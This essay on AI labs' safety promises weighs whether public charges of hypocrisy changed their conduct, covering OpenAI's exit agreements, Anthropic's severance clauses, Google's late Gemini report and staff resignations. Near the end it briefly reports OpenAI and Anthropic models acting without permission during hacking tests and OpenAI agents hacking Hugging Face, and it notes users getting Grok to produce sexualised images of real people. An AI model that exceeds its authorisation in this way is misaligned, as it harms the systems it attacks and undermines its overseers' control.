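Too few companies build the most advanced AI for anyone to repeat King's analysis on them. The nine in the AI Safety Index differ in size, country, products and ownership as well as in what they have promised, so Anthropic's safety brand is only one of several possible reasons critics single it out. Amer and Bonardi recall that in the 1990s, campaigners against sweatshops targeted Nike because it led its industry, although many of its competitors used sweatshops too. Anthropic's prominence at the time of its stock market listing may also have made it a target.

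A small industry also makes comparisons easier. Someone who is angry with a clothing company may not know how dozens of others treat their workers, but anyone who follows AI can name Anthropic's main rivals. Such comparisons can help Anthropic, because it ranks first in the index, but they also make it easy to see if Anthropic becomes more like OpenAI.

What a lab sells, and to whom, should affect how much criticism it receives. Breitinger and Bonardi studied criticism of 451 multinational companies in the media and online between 2006 and 2009. Large, visible companies received more of it, especially if they sold everyday goods such as food and clothing or worked in controversial industries such as tobacco and mining. A lab that sells mainly to businesses should escape some of this criticism, but AI is now controversial enough to offset much of that benefit. Business customers are also harder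 to recruit for a boycott, because a bank that has built its software around one model cannot switch as easily as a shopper can choose another brand of food.

Labs also depend on a small pool of researchers, and the boycott studies have no close equivalent to this. King counted newspaper articles and measured share returns, but did not count resignations. A public campaign could leave a lab's sales and share price unharmed and still drive away people it cannot easily replace, so these studies may underestimate how much a charge of hypocrisy harms a lab.

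xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded, shows what happens to a lab with weaker safety claims. In January 2026, users got its chatbot, Grok, to produce sexualised images of real people, including some who appeared to be children. Regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations into X, the social network on which the images spread. Their question was whether X had broken the law, and the answer did not depend on what xAI had promised. Critics had no need to call the company hypocritical, because the images would have been indefensible whatever it had said about safety.

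xAI does not escape the charge entirely, since Musk has warned about the dangers of AI for years. But the coalition behind the MisAnthropic Statement passed over xAI, which got an F in the index, to attack the top-ranked company over its safety branding. A lab that promises little can avoid that kind of attack, but it remains just as answerable to regulators for the harm it does.

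## Whether exposure makes labs change course: OpenAI's exit agreements and three other cases

There are too few AI labs for statistics on concessions, which are changes a company makes to its conduct or policy under pressure. But in four disputes, critics accused a lab of breaking its own standard and asked for something specific, and the lab responded in some way. The best documented dispute began in May 2024, when a journalist revealed OpenAI's exit agreements. Six days later, OpenAI gave up most of them.

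### What the exit agreements required

Like many start-ups, OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, which for many was worth more than their salary. Equity vests once an employee has worked long enough to earn it. People in Silicon Valley regard vested equity much like wages already paid, so they don't expect a former employer to take it back.

When someone left OpenAI, the company sent a letter giving them 60 days to sign a release or lose their vested equity. The release contained a non-disparagement clause, which barred them from criticising the company for life. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. A researcher who left over a safety concern therefore had to stay silent or risk losing equity that might be worth millions of dollars.

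OpenAI also pressed departing employees to sign quickly. Vox reviewed two cases in which the exit papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to get advice, a representative replied that the company needed the signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks, and a representative answered that not signing "could impact your equity" and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

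One former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then changed its threat. It had warned that it could cancel his equity, but now it said he would not be eligible for future tender offers, in which a private company lets staff sell their holdings. He would still own the equity but might have no way to sell it.

### From the first report to the memo

The story broke on Friday, May 17, the same week OpenAI launched a talking version of ChatGPT and the two leaders of its long-term safety team resigned. Outsiders wondered why former employees were saying so little. Piper (2024), who had seen OpenAI's exit agreement, reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that the agreement was the reason. She also reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly, left without signing it and gave up what would probably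 have been a huge sum.

Piper, a journalist at Vox, made the charge of hypocrisy herself, calling the agreements "highly ironic for a company that initially advertised itself as OpenAI". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had told her in 2019 that the company wanted broad input into how it governed the technology. Sam Altman had said in 2023 that "no one person should be trusted here". OpenAI had gained trust from such statements, but the agreements kept the former employees best placed to check them from speaking.

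OpenAI replied after publication that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper this was a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

Altman apologised on Saturday, May 18. He wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", and that the provision should never have been in any document. He called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running OpenAI, and said he had not known about it and should have. He invited former employees worried about an old agreement to contact him, but did not release all former employees from their agreements.

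On May 22, Vox published a second report, with documents. Chief strategy officer Jason Kwon's name was on the letter demanding a signature within 60 days, and chief operating officer Brad Lightcap's was on the secret agreement. On April 10, 2023, Altman had signed the founding papers of the company that held the equity. Under those papers, OpenAI could cancel the vested equity of anyone who did not sign a release, reduce to zero the holdings of anyone it dismissed, and choose who could take part in tender offers.

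These signatures made Altman's account harder to believe, though they do not prove that he lied on Saturday, since executives sign many long documents written by their lawyers. When Vox asked how the clauses had got into the documents without his knowledge, OpenAI did not directly answer. Kwon had told staff in a leaked message that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier. If so, some managers knew of the problem before the press did.

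OpenAI gave Vox a fuller statement that evening, and on Thursday, May 23, it sent former employees a memo. According to CNBC (2024), OpenAI said in the memo that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. It also said it would not enforce non-disparagement terms and would drop them from its standard exit paperwork. A spokesperson said the old language "doesn't reflect our values or the company we want to be".

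### What OpenAI did not give up

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered a majority of former employees. The one stated exception was for those whose clauses were mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. Senior people are more likely to have negotiated such terms, and some outsiders guessed that Anthropic's founders had done so.

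OpenAI also made no firm promise about tender offers. It told Vox that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked next, and that "we don't expect that to change". But its founding documents still gave it discretion over who could sell. Vox called the new terms a huge step forward from Altman's first apology, but wanted OpenAI to promise that it would never shut critics out of a sale.

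The dispute continued into the summer. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* describes how whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, to investigate whether OpenAI had illegally stopped staff from speaking about the risks of its technology. According to Whistleblower Network News, they objected that the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for telling the SEC itself. This complaint is narrower than Piper's but more dangerous for a company, because a regulator can punish a breach of its rules whatever the company has said about openness.

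Senators also sought further assurances from OpenAI after the May memo. Senator Schatz's office wrote to the company asking it to confirm that it would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements. Grassley (2024), a Republican senator, asked whether OpenAI had really removed the restrictive terms and requested copies of the new versions.

Lawmakers later dealt with part of the problem. Grassley introduced a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers in May 2025, and that September California's governor signed SB 53, the AI safety law that Anthropic had supported. SB 53 bars developers of the most advanced models from using contracts to stop certain safety staff from reporting catastrophic dangers to the authorities. It does not give former staff a general right to criticise a lab publicly, which OpenAI's agreements had taken away, so they still depend mostly on the labs' promises for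 that.

### Why OpenAI gave way so quickly

OpenAI may have changed course because it was charged with hypocrisy. If so, it should have dealt with the secret gag on former employees as well as the financial terms, since a company that has promised openness will find such a gag embarrassing even if nobody loses money. OpenAI did release people from the gag, and its apology said the agreements did not reflect its values. The apology is weak evidence, because most companies caught doing something unpopular say the same.

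Employees may simply have feared for their own money. Current staff held the same kind of equity as those who had left and would receive the same exit papers when they left. If this was why they were angry, we would expect OpenAI to reassure them quickly about their equity, which fits the first two days well. Vox's sources described a "firestorm" inside OpenAI, and both of the company's early statements were mainly about equity. But this fear gave current staff little reason to demand that former employees be free to criticise the company.

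If OpenAI changed course because it doubted the agreements were legal, we would expect it to back down whenever a lawyer objected, with or without publicity. When the former employee hired a lawyer, OpenAI did drop its original threat, but it replaced it with another. The agreements may also have been legally weak because a contract normally requires each side to give something, and OpenAI was offering people only what they had already earned. It may therefore have given up clauses that a court would not have enforced. But the clauses had been just as doubtful since 2019, so their legal weakness explains the timing only if publicity made a lawsuit more likely.

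OpenAI offered former employees little after the first report, then a general release on the day Vox printed the signatures, as we would expect if leaked proof was decisive. The documents made the charge of hypocrisy more believable, but they also raised the simpler question of whether Altman had told the truth on Saturday. Any chief executive would want to end that story quickly. Altman had particular reason to, because OpenAI's board had briefly dismissed him six months earlier, saying he was "not consistently candid".

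Finally, renouncing the power to cancel vested equity cost OpenAI no cash, since by its own account it had never used that power. If the low cost was why it gave way, almost any pressure would have worked, and the company would have kept whatever was still valuable to it. It did keep its discretion over tender offers. OpenAI was also under pressure from several directions, which gave it good reason to resolve the least expensive problem. Fortune (2024) listed Altman's other troubles that month, including the actor Scarlett Johansson's complaint that one of ChatGPT's voices sounded like hers.

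Ease can't fully explain the change, though, because the clauses had been just as easy to drop every year since 2019, and OpenAI dropped them only after Piper's report. Kwon's remark suggests that a repair was already under way, but Vox had emails from that spring in which the company was still pressing people to sign. Some kind of exposure therefore made the difference. It is unclear whether OpenAI's professed higher standard mattered, or whether staff anger and a doubtful story from the chief executive would have been enough at any company. A similar case in which nobody's equity was at risk would help to separate these explanations.

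### Anthropic's own non-disparagement clauses

Anthropic provided such a case a few weeks later. Oliver Habryka, who would later criticise its change to the Responsible Scaling Policy, wrote in an online discussion that Anthropic had also made departing staff sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in July 2024 that the company had never tied such clauses to vested equity. He said it had put them in its standard severance agreements, which usually go to people the company dismisses, and in some contracts outside the United States.

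McCandlish conceded that this routine use "conflicts with our mission". He said Anthropic had been removing the clauses since June 1, that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and that the company would not enforce the agreements against people who raised safety concerns. He also asked critics to "keep up the pressure on us and other AI developers".

Neel Nanda, a researcher who had left Anthropic in 2022 after six months, published the terms of his agreement. In return for a cash payment, he and the company each promised not to make "any disparaging or untrue remark" about the other. The clause allowed reports of crimes and regulatory breaches to the authorities. Both had to keep the agreement's "terms and existence" confidential. Nanda had no equity to lose, and Anthropic had paid for an independent lawyer to advise him, which he thought was unusual and to its credit.

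Anthropic released Nanda from both the non-disparagement and the confidentiality terms when he asked. His non-disparagement clause was mutual, so this went further than OpenAI's general release, which had left mutual clauses in force. But Anthropic's general offer was narrower and covered only concerns about safety. Others had to ask for a full release, and Nanda could not promise that they would get one.

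McCandlish's reply also started a new dispute. He said that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Habryka answered that the ones he knew of clearly forbade it, and a former employee said the same of his own. Nanda's text supports their account. McCandlish then said he was not denying that Anthropic had used confidential agreements. Another commenter asked why the company had waited for someone else to find out instead of speaking up when the OpenAI story broke.

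Nobody's vested equity was at risk at Anthropic, so staff fears about money cannot explain what it did. Its clauses were also ordinary. A start-up founder in the discussion said that two standard severance templates he had received, one from an investor and one from a law firm, both contained the same pair of terms. Few people would have attacked a lab that promises little, like the invented Quarry, for using a normal template. Anthropic's critics had a complaint because it claimed to be more open about safety than a normal company, and McCandlish accepted that standard in his answer. The Anthropic case is therefore better evidence than the OpenAI episode that a professed standard can itself produce a concession.

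The dates also suggest that exposing one lab can lead another to change course. By McCandlish's account, Anthropic began removing its clauses nine days after OpenAI's memo and before Habryka's complaint. If that is right, public criticism of Anthropic brought disclosure and the release of former staff, but Anthropic had already decided to change the contracts, at a time when its managers could see what had just happened to a rival. The concession did Anthropic very little harm, however. Nanda first used his new freedom to say that he had nothing "too disparaging to say" and was broadly a fan of the company, although he worried about its willingness to push AI capabilities forward.

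### OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control

Critics asked OpenAI to give up much more when it set out to change its structure. Since 2019 its for-profit arm had answered to the board of its nonprofit parent. OpenAI had used this arrangement to show that its mission came before investors, and Altman had said in 2023, "The board can fire me. I think that's important."

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that would run the business. The nonprofit would receive shares and do charitable work, but would lose control of the business. Former employees, academics and charities objected that OpenAI was giving up the safeguard it had built its reputation on. In April 2025, a group of them asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the plan.

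OpenAI changed the plan on May 5, 2025, and said the nonprofit would stay in control. It said it made this decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. The restructuring went ahead in October. It ended the cap on investors' profits, but the nonprofit kept the power to appoint the new corporation's directors and received a stake of about 26%. The attorneys general also obtained conditions, including a safety committee under the nonprofit with the power to halt a model's release.

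Critics therefore got a valuable part of what they wanted. Investors had wanted a simpler company, and SoftBank, the largest investor in the latest funding round, could have reduced its investment if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025. But the attorneys general, unlike journalists and former employees, supervise charities and could have gone to court to stop one from improperly giving up its assets or purpose. Elon Musk was also suing OpenAI over the restructuring.

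The charge of hypocrisy may still have contributed. Officials are more likely to scrutinize a restructuring that former employees and well-known scientists have denounced, which is why the campaigners addressed their letter to officials. OpenAI had also written its purpose into the founding documents of a charity, so abandoning that purpose could be unlawful as well as hypocritical. Most of labs' statements about safety appear in blog posts and voluntary policies, which give an attorney general much weaker grounds to act.

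The revised plan did not satisfy two nonprofit watchdogs, which in June 2025 released "The OpenAI Files", a collection of legal documents, press reports and insiders' accounts. They used it to question the company's commitment to safety and to call for reforms as it moved towards a more profit-driven model (Nolan, 2025). By then, OpenAI had made its main concession, to officials who could have blocked the plan.

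### Google's late safety report

Google relies less on safety branding than Anthropic does, but it has made public promises about safety. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, it and other AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which no government could enforce. The companies agreed to assess the risks of their most advanced models before deploying them, report the results publicly, and explain how outsiders such as governments took part in the testing.

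On March 25, 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which a developer describes how it built and tested a model. Google's head of product for Gemini said on April 3 that the release was "experimental" and that a card would follow. But Google had already offered the model to all its free users. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported on April 9 that critics thought the company had broken its word (*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*).

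Google published a short model card on April 16, 22 days after the release. On April 28 it added a 17-page account of its tests, which had found "significant" though not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. The account mentioned outside testers but did not name them. According to PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, in further reports up to June Google still did not name them or say whether any government had taken part. Critics can claim some credit for the April documents, but Google had said before Nolan and Kahn's article that it would publish a card.

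PauseAI then called a protest for June 30 outside Google DeepMind's London office, expecting more than 100 people. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) describes it as the group's biggest so far. Volunteers also emailed their members of parliament, and on August 29 the group published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, who runs the lab. The press counted 60 parliamentarians among the signatories, and the online list has 63, from more than ten parties.

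PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". It demanded that Google treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timetable for the safety reports on all its future models, and state which government agencies and outside groups tested each model, and when. The letter also reminded Hassabis that he expected human-level AI within perhaps five years. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford and a signatory, compared Google to a carmaker that asks the public to report back when the brakes fail.

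Google did not admit any breach. According to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, its spokesperson said that the company was fulfilling its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked the model. But Google gave TIME some of the information that the letter asked for. It named three outside testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and disclosed that the British institute had received the model only after its release. The timing strengthened the charge, because government testing is meant partly to find dangers before the public has access.

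TIME also reported similar lapses at other labs. xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, and OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish one for its Deep Research tool, as long as Google had taken. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI's British branch, said the group had focused on Google because DeepMind's headquarters were nearby, in London. Location therefore mattered as much as Google's promises in the group's choice of target.

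Google's later record is mixed. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), issued in November, goes through each category of danger and says that independent groups used their own methods to test a similar, earlier version of the model. The sections on those tests identify the groups only as "third party evaluator(s)". Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, saw no reason not to name them. The next month, Google DeepMind (2025) named the same three companies as partners in testing its models, including Gemini 3. European rules for advanced models had begun to apply in August, so Google had another reason to publish more besides the parliamentarians' letter.

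In early 2026, Google released a much stronger version of its Gemini 3 Deep Think system with no safety results. It argued that its own framework did not require them, then said it had run extra tests and would share them soon. The model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro followed shortly afterwards and gave only brief summaries of the most important tests. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, thezvi called both releases unacceptable. He quoted Nathan Calvin, who saw "really bad incentives if companies that do nothing get a free pass" while those that disclose risks face scrutiny. The 2025 campaign may have had other effects, but it did not establish the timetable that the letter had asked for.

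### What the four cases have in common

| | OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024 | Anthropic's severance terms, 2024 | OpenAI's restructuring, 2024–2025 | Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro report, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | Openness and accountability | Unusual care and candour about safety | A nonprofit in control | Public reports on risks and testing |
| Breach alleged | Lifelong gag, with vested equity at stake | Secret non-disparagement clauses | Handing control to a profit-making company | Late report, outside testers unnamed |
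| Demand | Release former staff and protect their equity | Disclose the clauses and release former staff | Keep the nonprofit in control | Define deployment, set a timetable, name testers |
| Cost of yielding | Low | Very low | High | Low for names, higher for a timetable |
| Other pressures | Staff anger, doubtful legality, leaks, other scandals | OpenAI's example | Attorneys general, Musk's lawsuit, investors pulling the other way | Later European rules |
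| Outcome | Most former staff released within six days | Clauses dropped, full release on request | Control kept, profit cap removed | Names given after nearly five months, no timetable |

A former campaigner at The Humane League, an animal welfare charity, said that in his experience companies gave in to a campaign when they expected resisting to cost at least as much as meeting the demand. He called this an oversimplification, since the people who run companies sometimes just want to do the right thing, but he thought it explained most of the differences between companies that gave in and those that did not.

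When a company yields, an outsider learns only that it expected to lose at least as much by refusing as by yielding. If it had little to lose by yielding, the threat may have been small too. OpenAI's and Anthropic's reversals are therefore weak evidence of how much pressure a charge of hypocrisy can exert, even though OpenAI's looked dramatic. We learn more from a refusal when the demand is easy to meet, because even a small threat should have been enough. Google took nearly five months after the first press criticism to name three testing companies, which suggests that its critics could not threaten it with much.

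Google's refusal to set a timetable is harder to interpret. Writing a report takes little effort, but promising to have it ready on the day of release could delay a launch, and Google had wanted to get Gemini 2.5 Pro to people "asap". The campaigner also mentions that if a company yields, activists may decide it is an easy target. That may be why Google supplied some of the information while insisting that it had done nothing wrong.

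The contrast between Google and the other two companies fits the view that safety branding makes a lab easier to pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic had recruited people on the strength of their principles, and both gave way within weeks to demands that were easy to meet. Google had signed a specific written pledge and broke at least the spirit of it, but was slower to respond. However, Google also earns most of its money from products unrelated to the dispute, and its late report did not threaten employees' pay. With so few cases, nobody can say how much of the difference comes from the brand.

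None of these cases shows a lab making a major concession because of a charge of hypocrisy alone. The only major concession came when officials could have gone to court. When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, it withdrew a burdensome promise even though it could expect critics to object. Exposure does seem to cause smaller concessions, because OpenAI and Anthropic could easily have dropped their clauses for years but did so only after people complained.

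The campaigner expected this difficulty. A food company that switches to cage-free eggs pays somewhat more for one ingredient, so it knows the most it can lose. A lab that slows down may fall behind rivals in an enormous market, and he doubted that its losses would have any limit. He recalled that Google, with over 90% of the search market, went into a "code-red" panic when Microsoft added a chatbot to its much smaller search engine. If labs value their lead that highly, critics would have to threaten them with gigantic losses to get them to adopt a serious safeguard.

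He became less sure of this after another contributor pointed out that a race also makes resisting more damaging. If losing a few months is disastrous, a campaign that distracts managers or drives away engineers for a few months is a serious threat. In the notation above, competition increases both R and Y, and which increases more depends on the demand. A pause directly takes away a lab's lead, so Y grows at least as fast as R. Publishing safety reports earlier or allowing outside testing would set a lab back much less, and a lab worried about losing staff or customers might prefer to agree to it.

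Middling demands like these have to be precise. The campaigner found that food companies would say they were "committed to animal welfare" but resisted promising to meet a named standard. When no suitable standard existed, his movement got companies to commit in advance to whatever an independent certifier approved. He wished AI had such a body, so that a lab could agree to publish the results of tests someone else had chosen. Without one, Google's promise to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" leaves the company to decide what is appropriate.

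A small concession can also make a later one more likely if it lets people speak. Former OpenAI employees were among those who publicly opposed its restructuring in 2025. Under the old exit agreements, any of them who had signed could have lost their vested equity for speaking out. OpenAI gave up very little when it released them from those terms in May 2024, but doing so made it harder for the company to resist its critics in the next dispute.

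## How much leverage mission-driven researchers give critics

The people who know how to train a lab's models are usually harder to replace than its customers. Some of them joined largely because of the lab's stated mission. Critics who change what these people think of the lab can threaten it with a greater loss than most boycotts could cause.

### How criticism reaches the research team

Nolan (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that only a fairly small group of researchers and engineers has the experience to train and improve the most advanced models. At a lab with a safety brand, many of them share values and friends with the lab's critics. Anthropic employees have talked with critics over drinks about whether the company once promised not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. Critics also address staff directly in their writing, asking them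 to decide in advance what evidence would make them leave.

Employees who believe a charge of hypocrisy against their lab can resign, speak out, or stay and refuse certain work. Those who resign may take rare skills to a competitor. They can also tell journalists and officials what happened inside the lab. People tend to believe former employees more than outsiders, especially if the employees gave up money to speak.

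A charge of hypocrisy costs the lab roughly N × d × C in expected departures, where N is the number of people it would struggle to replace, d is how much the charge raises each one's chance of leaving within a year, and C is the cost of each departure. If 100 such people each become five percentage points more likely to leave, the lab can expect to lose five more of them. At an invented cost of $100 million each, that is $500 million, and any concession that costs less and keeps them is worth making. Nobody outside the labs knows the real values, but a charge can be expensive without convincing most of the staff.

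Critics of a food or clothing brand have little leverage through its workers. Most of the people who make its goods do it for the pay, often at a supplier, and the company can train replacements fairly quickly. Some brands attract idealists, but a clothing designer who resigns on principle doesn't set the company back months against its rivals. Campaigners against sweatshops are also less likely to be friends with a brand's senior designers than AI safety campaigners are to know people at Anthropic.

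### Google's Project Maven

Staff can have this kind of power at a company without a safety brand. In 2017 Google began work on Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Most employees learned of it early the next year. About 4,000 signed a letter saying that Google "should not be in the business of war", and around a dozen resigned. A separate group of nine engineers refused to build a security feature that Google needed for sensitive military work, and managers postponed it. On June 1, 2018, Google told staff that it would not renew the Maven contract when it expired. A week later it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

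The protesters' letter appealed to a standard Google had professed, its old motto "Don't be evil". But Google had not recruited them by promising to be more careful with AI than its rivals. The protest worked because thousands of skilled people supported it and giving in cost Google little. Managers had told staff the contract was worth only $9 million, although internal emails suggested it could lead to far more.

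Google's concession did not last. In 2024 it fired about 50 employees after sit-ins against a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government, and in February 2025 it removed the pledge on weapons from its principles. Sit-ins are more disruptive than a letter, so the two protests aren't directly comparable, but Google was plainly less anxious to please its staff than in 2018.

### The letter that brought Altman back

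OpenAI's employees used much greater power in November 2023 to get their chief executive, Sam Altman, reinstated. The board dismissed him on Friday, November 17. By the following Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Altman had his job back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

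By threatening to leave, OpenAI's mission-driven staff helped Altman, the chief executive, defeat the board appointed to oversee him, even though the board's job was to put the mission before profit. The directors had accused him of a lack of candour without giving staff a single example, so employees had no charge they could check. Employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. Many of them probably also believed that the company would do more good with Altman than without him.

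Anthropic has given its employees a formal role that could work in a similar way. Its prospectus describes Class E shares, which go to staff other than the co-founders, have no financial value and carry votes only on "certain limited matters". In Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees can together overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses most of the directors. Staff could therefore protect the trustees by voting against the founders, but if they react as OpenAI's staff did, they will help the founders overrule the trustees.

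### Jan Leike and the 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. The company pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to the work over the next four years, and it invited researchers to apply. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

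Kahn reported in Fortune that month that the team had never received anything close to the promised 20%, according to about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more computing power. This is an unusually strong charge of hypocrisy because the promise contained a number, OpenAI had used the promise in recruiting, and one of the accusers had run the team that was supposed to benefit. OpenAI's best defence was that the pledge covered four years, so it could still have supplied most of the computing power later.

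Altman answered that Leike was right and that OpenAI had "a lot more to do", but OpenAI did not rebuild the team. When senators asked about the pledge that summer, OpenAI told them it had always meant the 20% for safety work across the whole company. The 2023 announcement had tied the figure to controlling superintelligence. The broader definition made the pledge much easier to meet, because general safety work could include making today's chatbot more polite.

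Leike's departure made the charge believable and drew senators' attention to the pledge, but it did not get his former colleagues the computing power they had been promised. He joined Anthropic before the end of the month, so OpenAI's broken promise strengthened a competitor. That hurt OpenAI, though not in the way that critics of the whole industry would choose.

### Daniel Kokotajlo and the "right to warn"

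Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, had more leverage over the company. He believed refusing would cost him equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth, which made it hard to accuse him of criticising OpenAI for personal gain. Refusing also left him free to talk. OpenAI later let him keep the equity.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former lab employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 had worked at OpenAI and two, including Neel Nanda, at Google DeepMind. They asked AI companies to stop using contracts to prevent criticism about risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against employees who went public after other channels had failed.

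OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline. The protections that California later passed in SB 53 were narrower than those the letter requested. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. This suggests that current employees, who have the most recent knowledge and can also withhold their labour, found it hardest to speak.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had mostly escaped public resignations of this kind until September 2026. Jacob Coxon announced his departure on the evening of September 8 in a post reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026). By the next day, the post had more than 115 million views, according to *Scoop* (Mills, 2026).

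Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity vested. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still held equity in OpenAI, which could give him a financial reason to harm Anthropic, but he criticized OpenAI at least as harshly. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's staff understood the risks and were "locked in a race to get there first".

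Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or skip steps in overseeing its models. His resignation shows that someone who joined for the mission may leave over the whole industry's direction even if he thinks his own employer has kept to its standards so far.

The resignation quickly led other insiders to speak. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, publicly agreed that people there believe AI could kill everyone. He added that the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence behave as intended, and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". These public statements by two team leaders made the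 accusation of "doom marketing" harder to believe, and also made it harder to accuse the company of hiding the danger.

About two weeks before Coxon resigned, Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, an independent group that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he wrote that Coxon's resignation made him want to say more straight away. He stressed that the problem was "not about one particular company", and that competition pushes all of them to spend too little on safety. He thought it was partly luck that Anthropic had not had an incident as severe as the one in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

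The companies' conduct changed much less than the conversation did. By the time Coxon resigned, both OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without permission during hacking tests. Nolan attributes these steps partly to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading labs called for tools to slow automated AI development. OpenAI nonetheless began training a significantly more powerful model on August 28. Seven weeks after Coxon left, Anthropic filed a prospectus whose business plan depended on recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic would accept outside evaluators working inside the company, but would slow frontier development only if the rest of the industry did too.

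The July letter is better evidence of staff power than Coxon's resignation, because more than a thousand people who still work at the labs can withhold far more work than one person who has left. But as Nolan describes the letter, its signers were asking for new tools, not accusing one lab of hypocrisy. And even without the letter, the hacking incidents would have given both companies reason to stop and investigate.

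### Retention and moves between labs

The available figures show that Anthropic retains its staff well, which is evidence that charges of hypocrisy do not drive many researchers away. The table combines retention figures from the venture capital firm SignalFire, reported in TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, with newer figures that the data company Zeki gave to Nolan. Zeki counts only research and advanced engineering staff.

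| Company | Still there two years after joining (hired 2021 to early 2023) | Hires for each departure | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) | Not given |

Anthropic also gains from moves between labs. Fortune (2025) reported SignalFire's finding that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. For DeepMind, the ratio was almost 11 to 1. SignalFire thought some of this was to be expected because Anthropic was "the hot new startup" and many people at DeepMind were ready for a move. SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025) adds that 88% of people offered a technical job at Anthropic accepted it.

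The ratio of hires to departures makes a fast-growing company look better at keeping staff, because it rises with hiring even if just as many people leave. Dividing the growth rate by the ratio minus one removes most of this effect and gives departures as a share of the staff at the start of the year. This share is about 7% for Anthropic (1.52 ÷ 21) and about 21% for OpenAI (0.97 ÷ 4.7). These estimates are rough, since the growth rates are averages over several years and the ratios are for 2025 alone. But they suggest that Anthropic loses a smaller share of its researchers than OpenAI, and doesn't just hire faster.

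OpenAI's lower retention is weak evidence that broken promises drive people away, even though SignalFire's two-year periods overlap with the months when OpenAI's staff were arguing over the board, Leike's team and the exit agreements. Meta's retention was slightly lower still, and people didn't join Meta because it promised to put safety first. High pay elsewhere could explain both figures.

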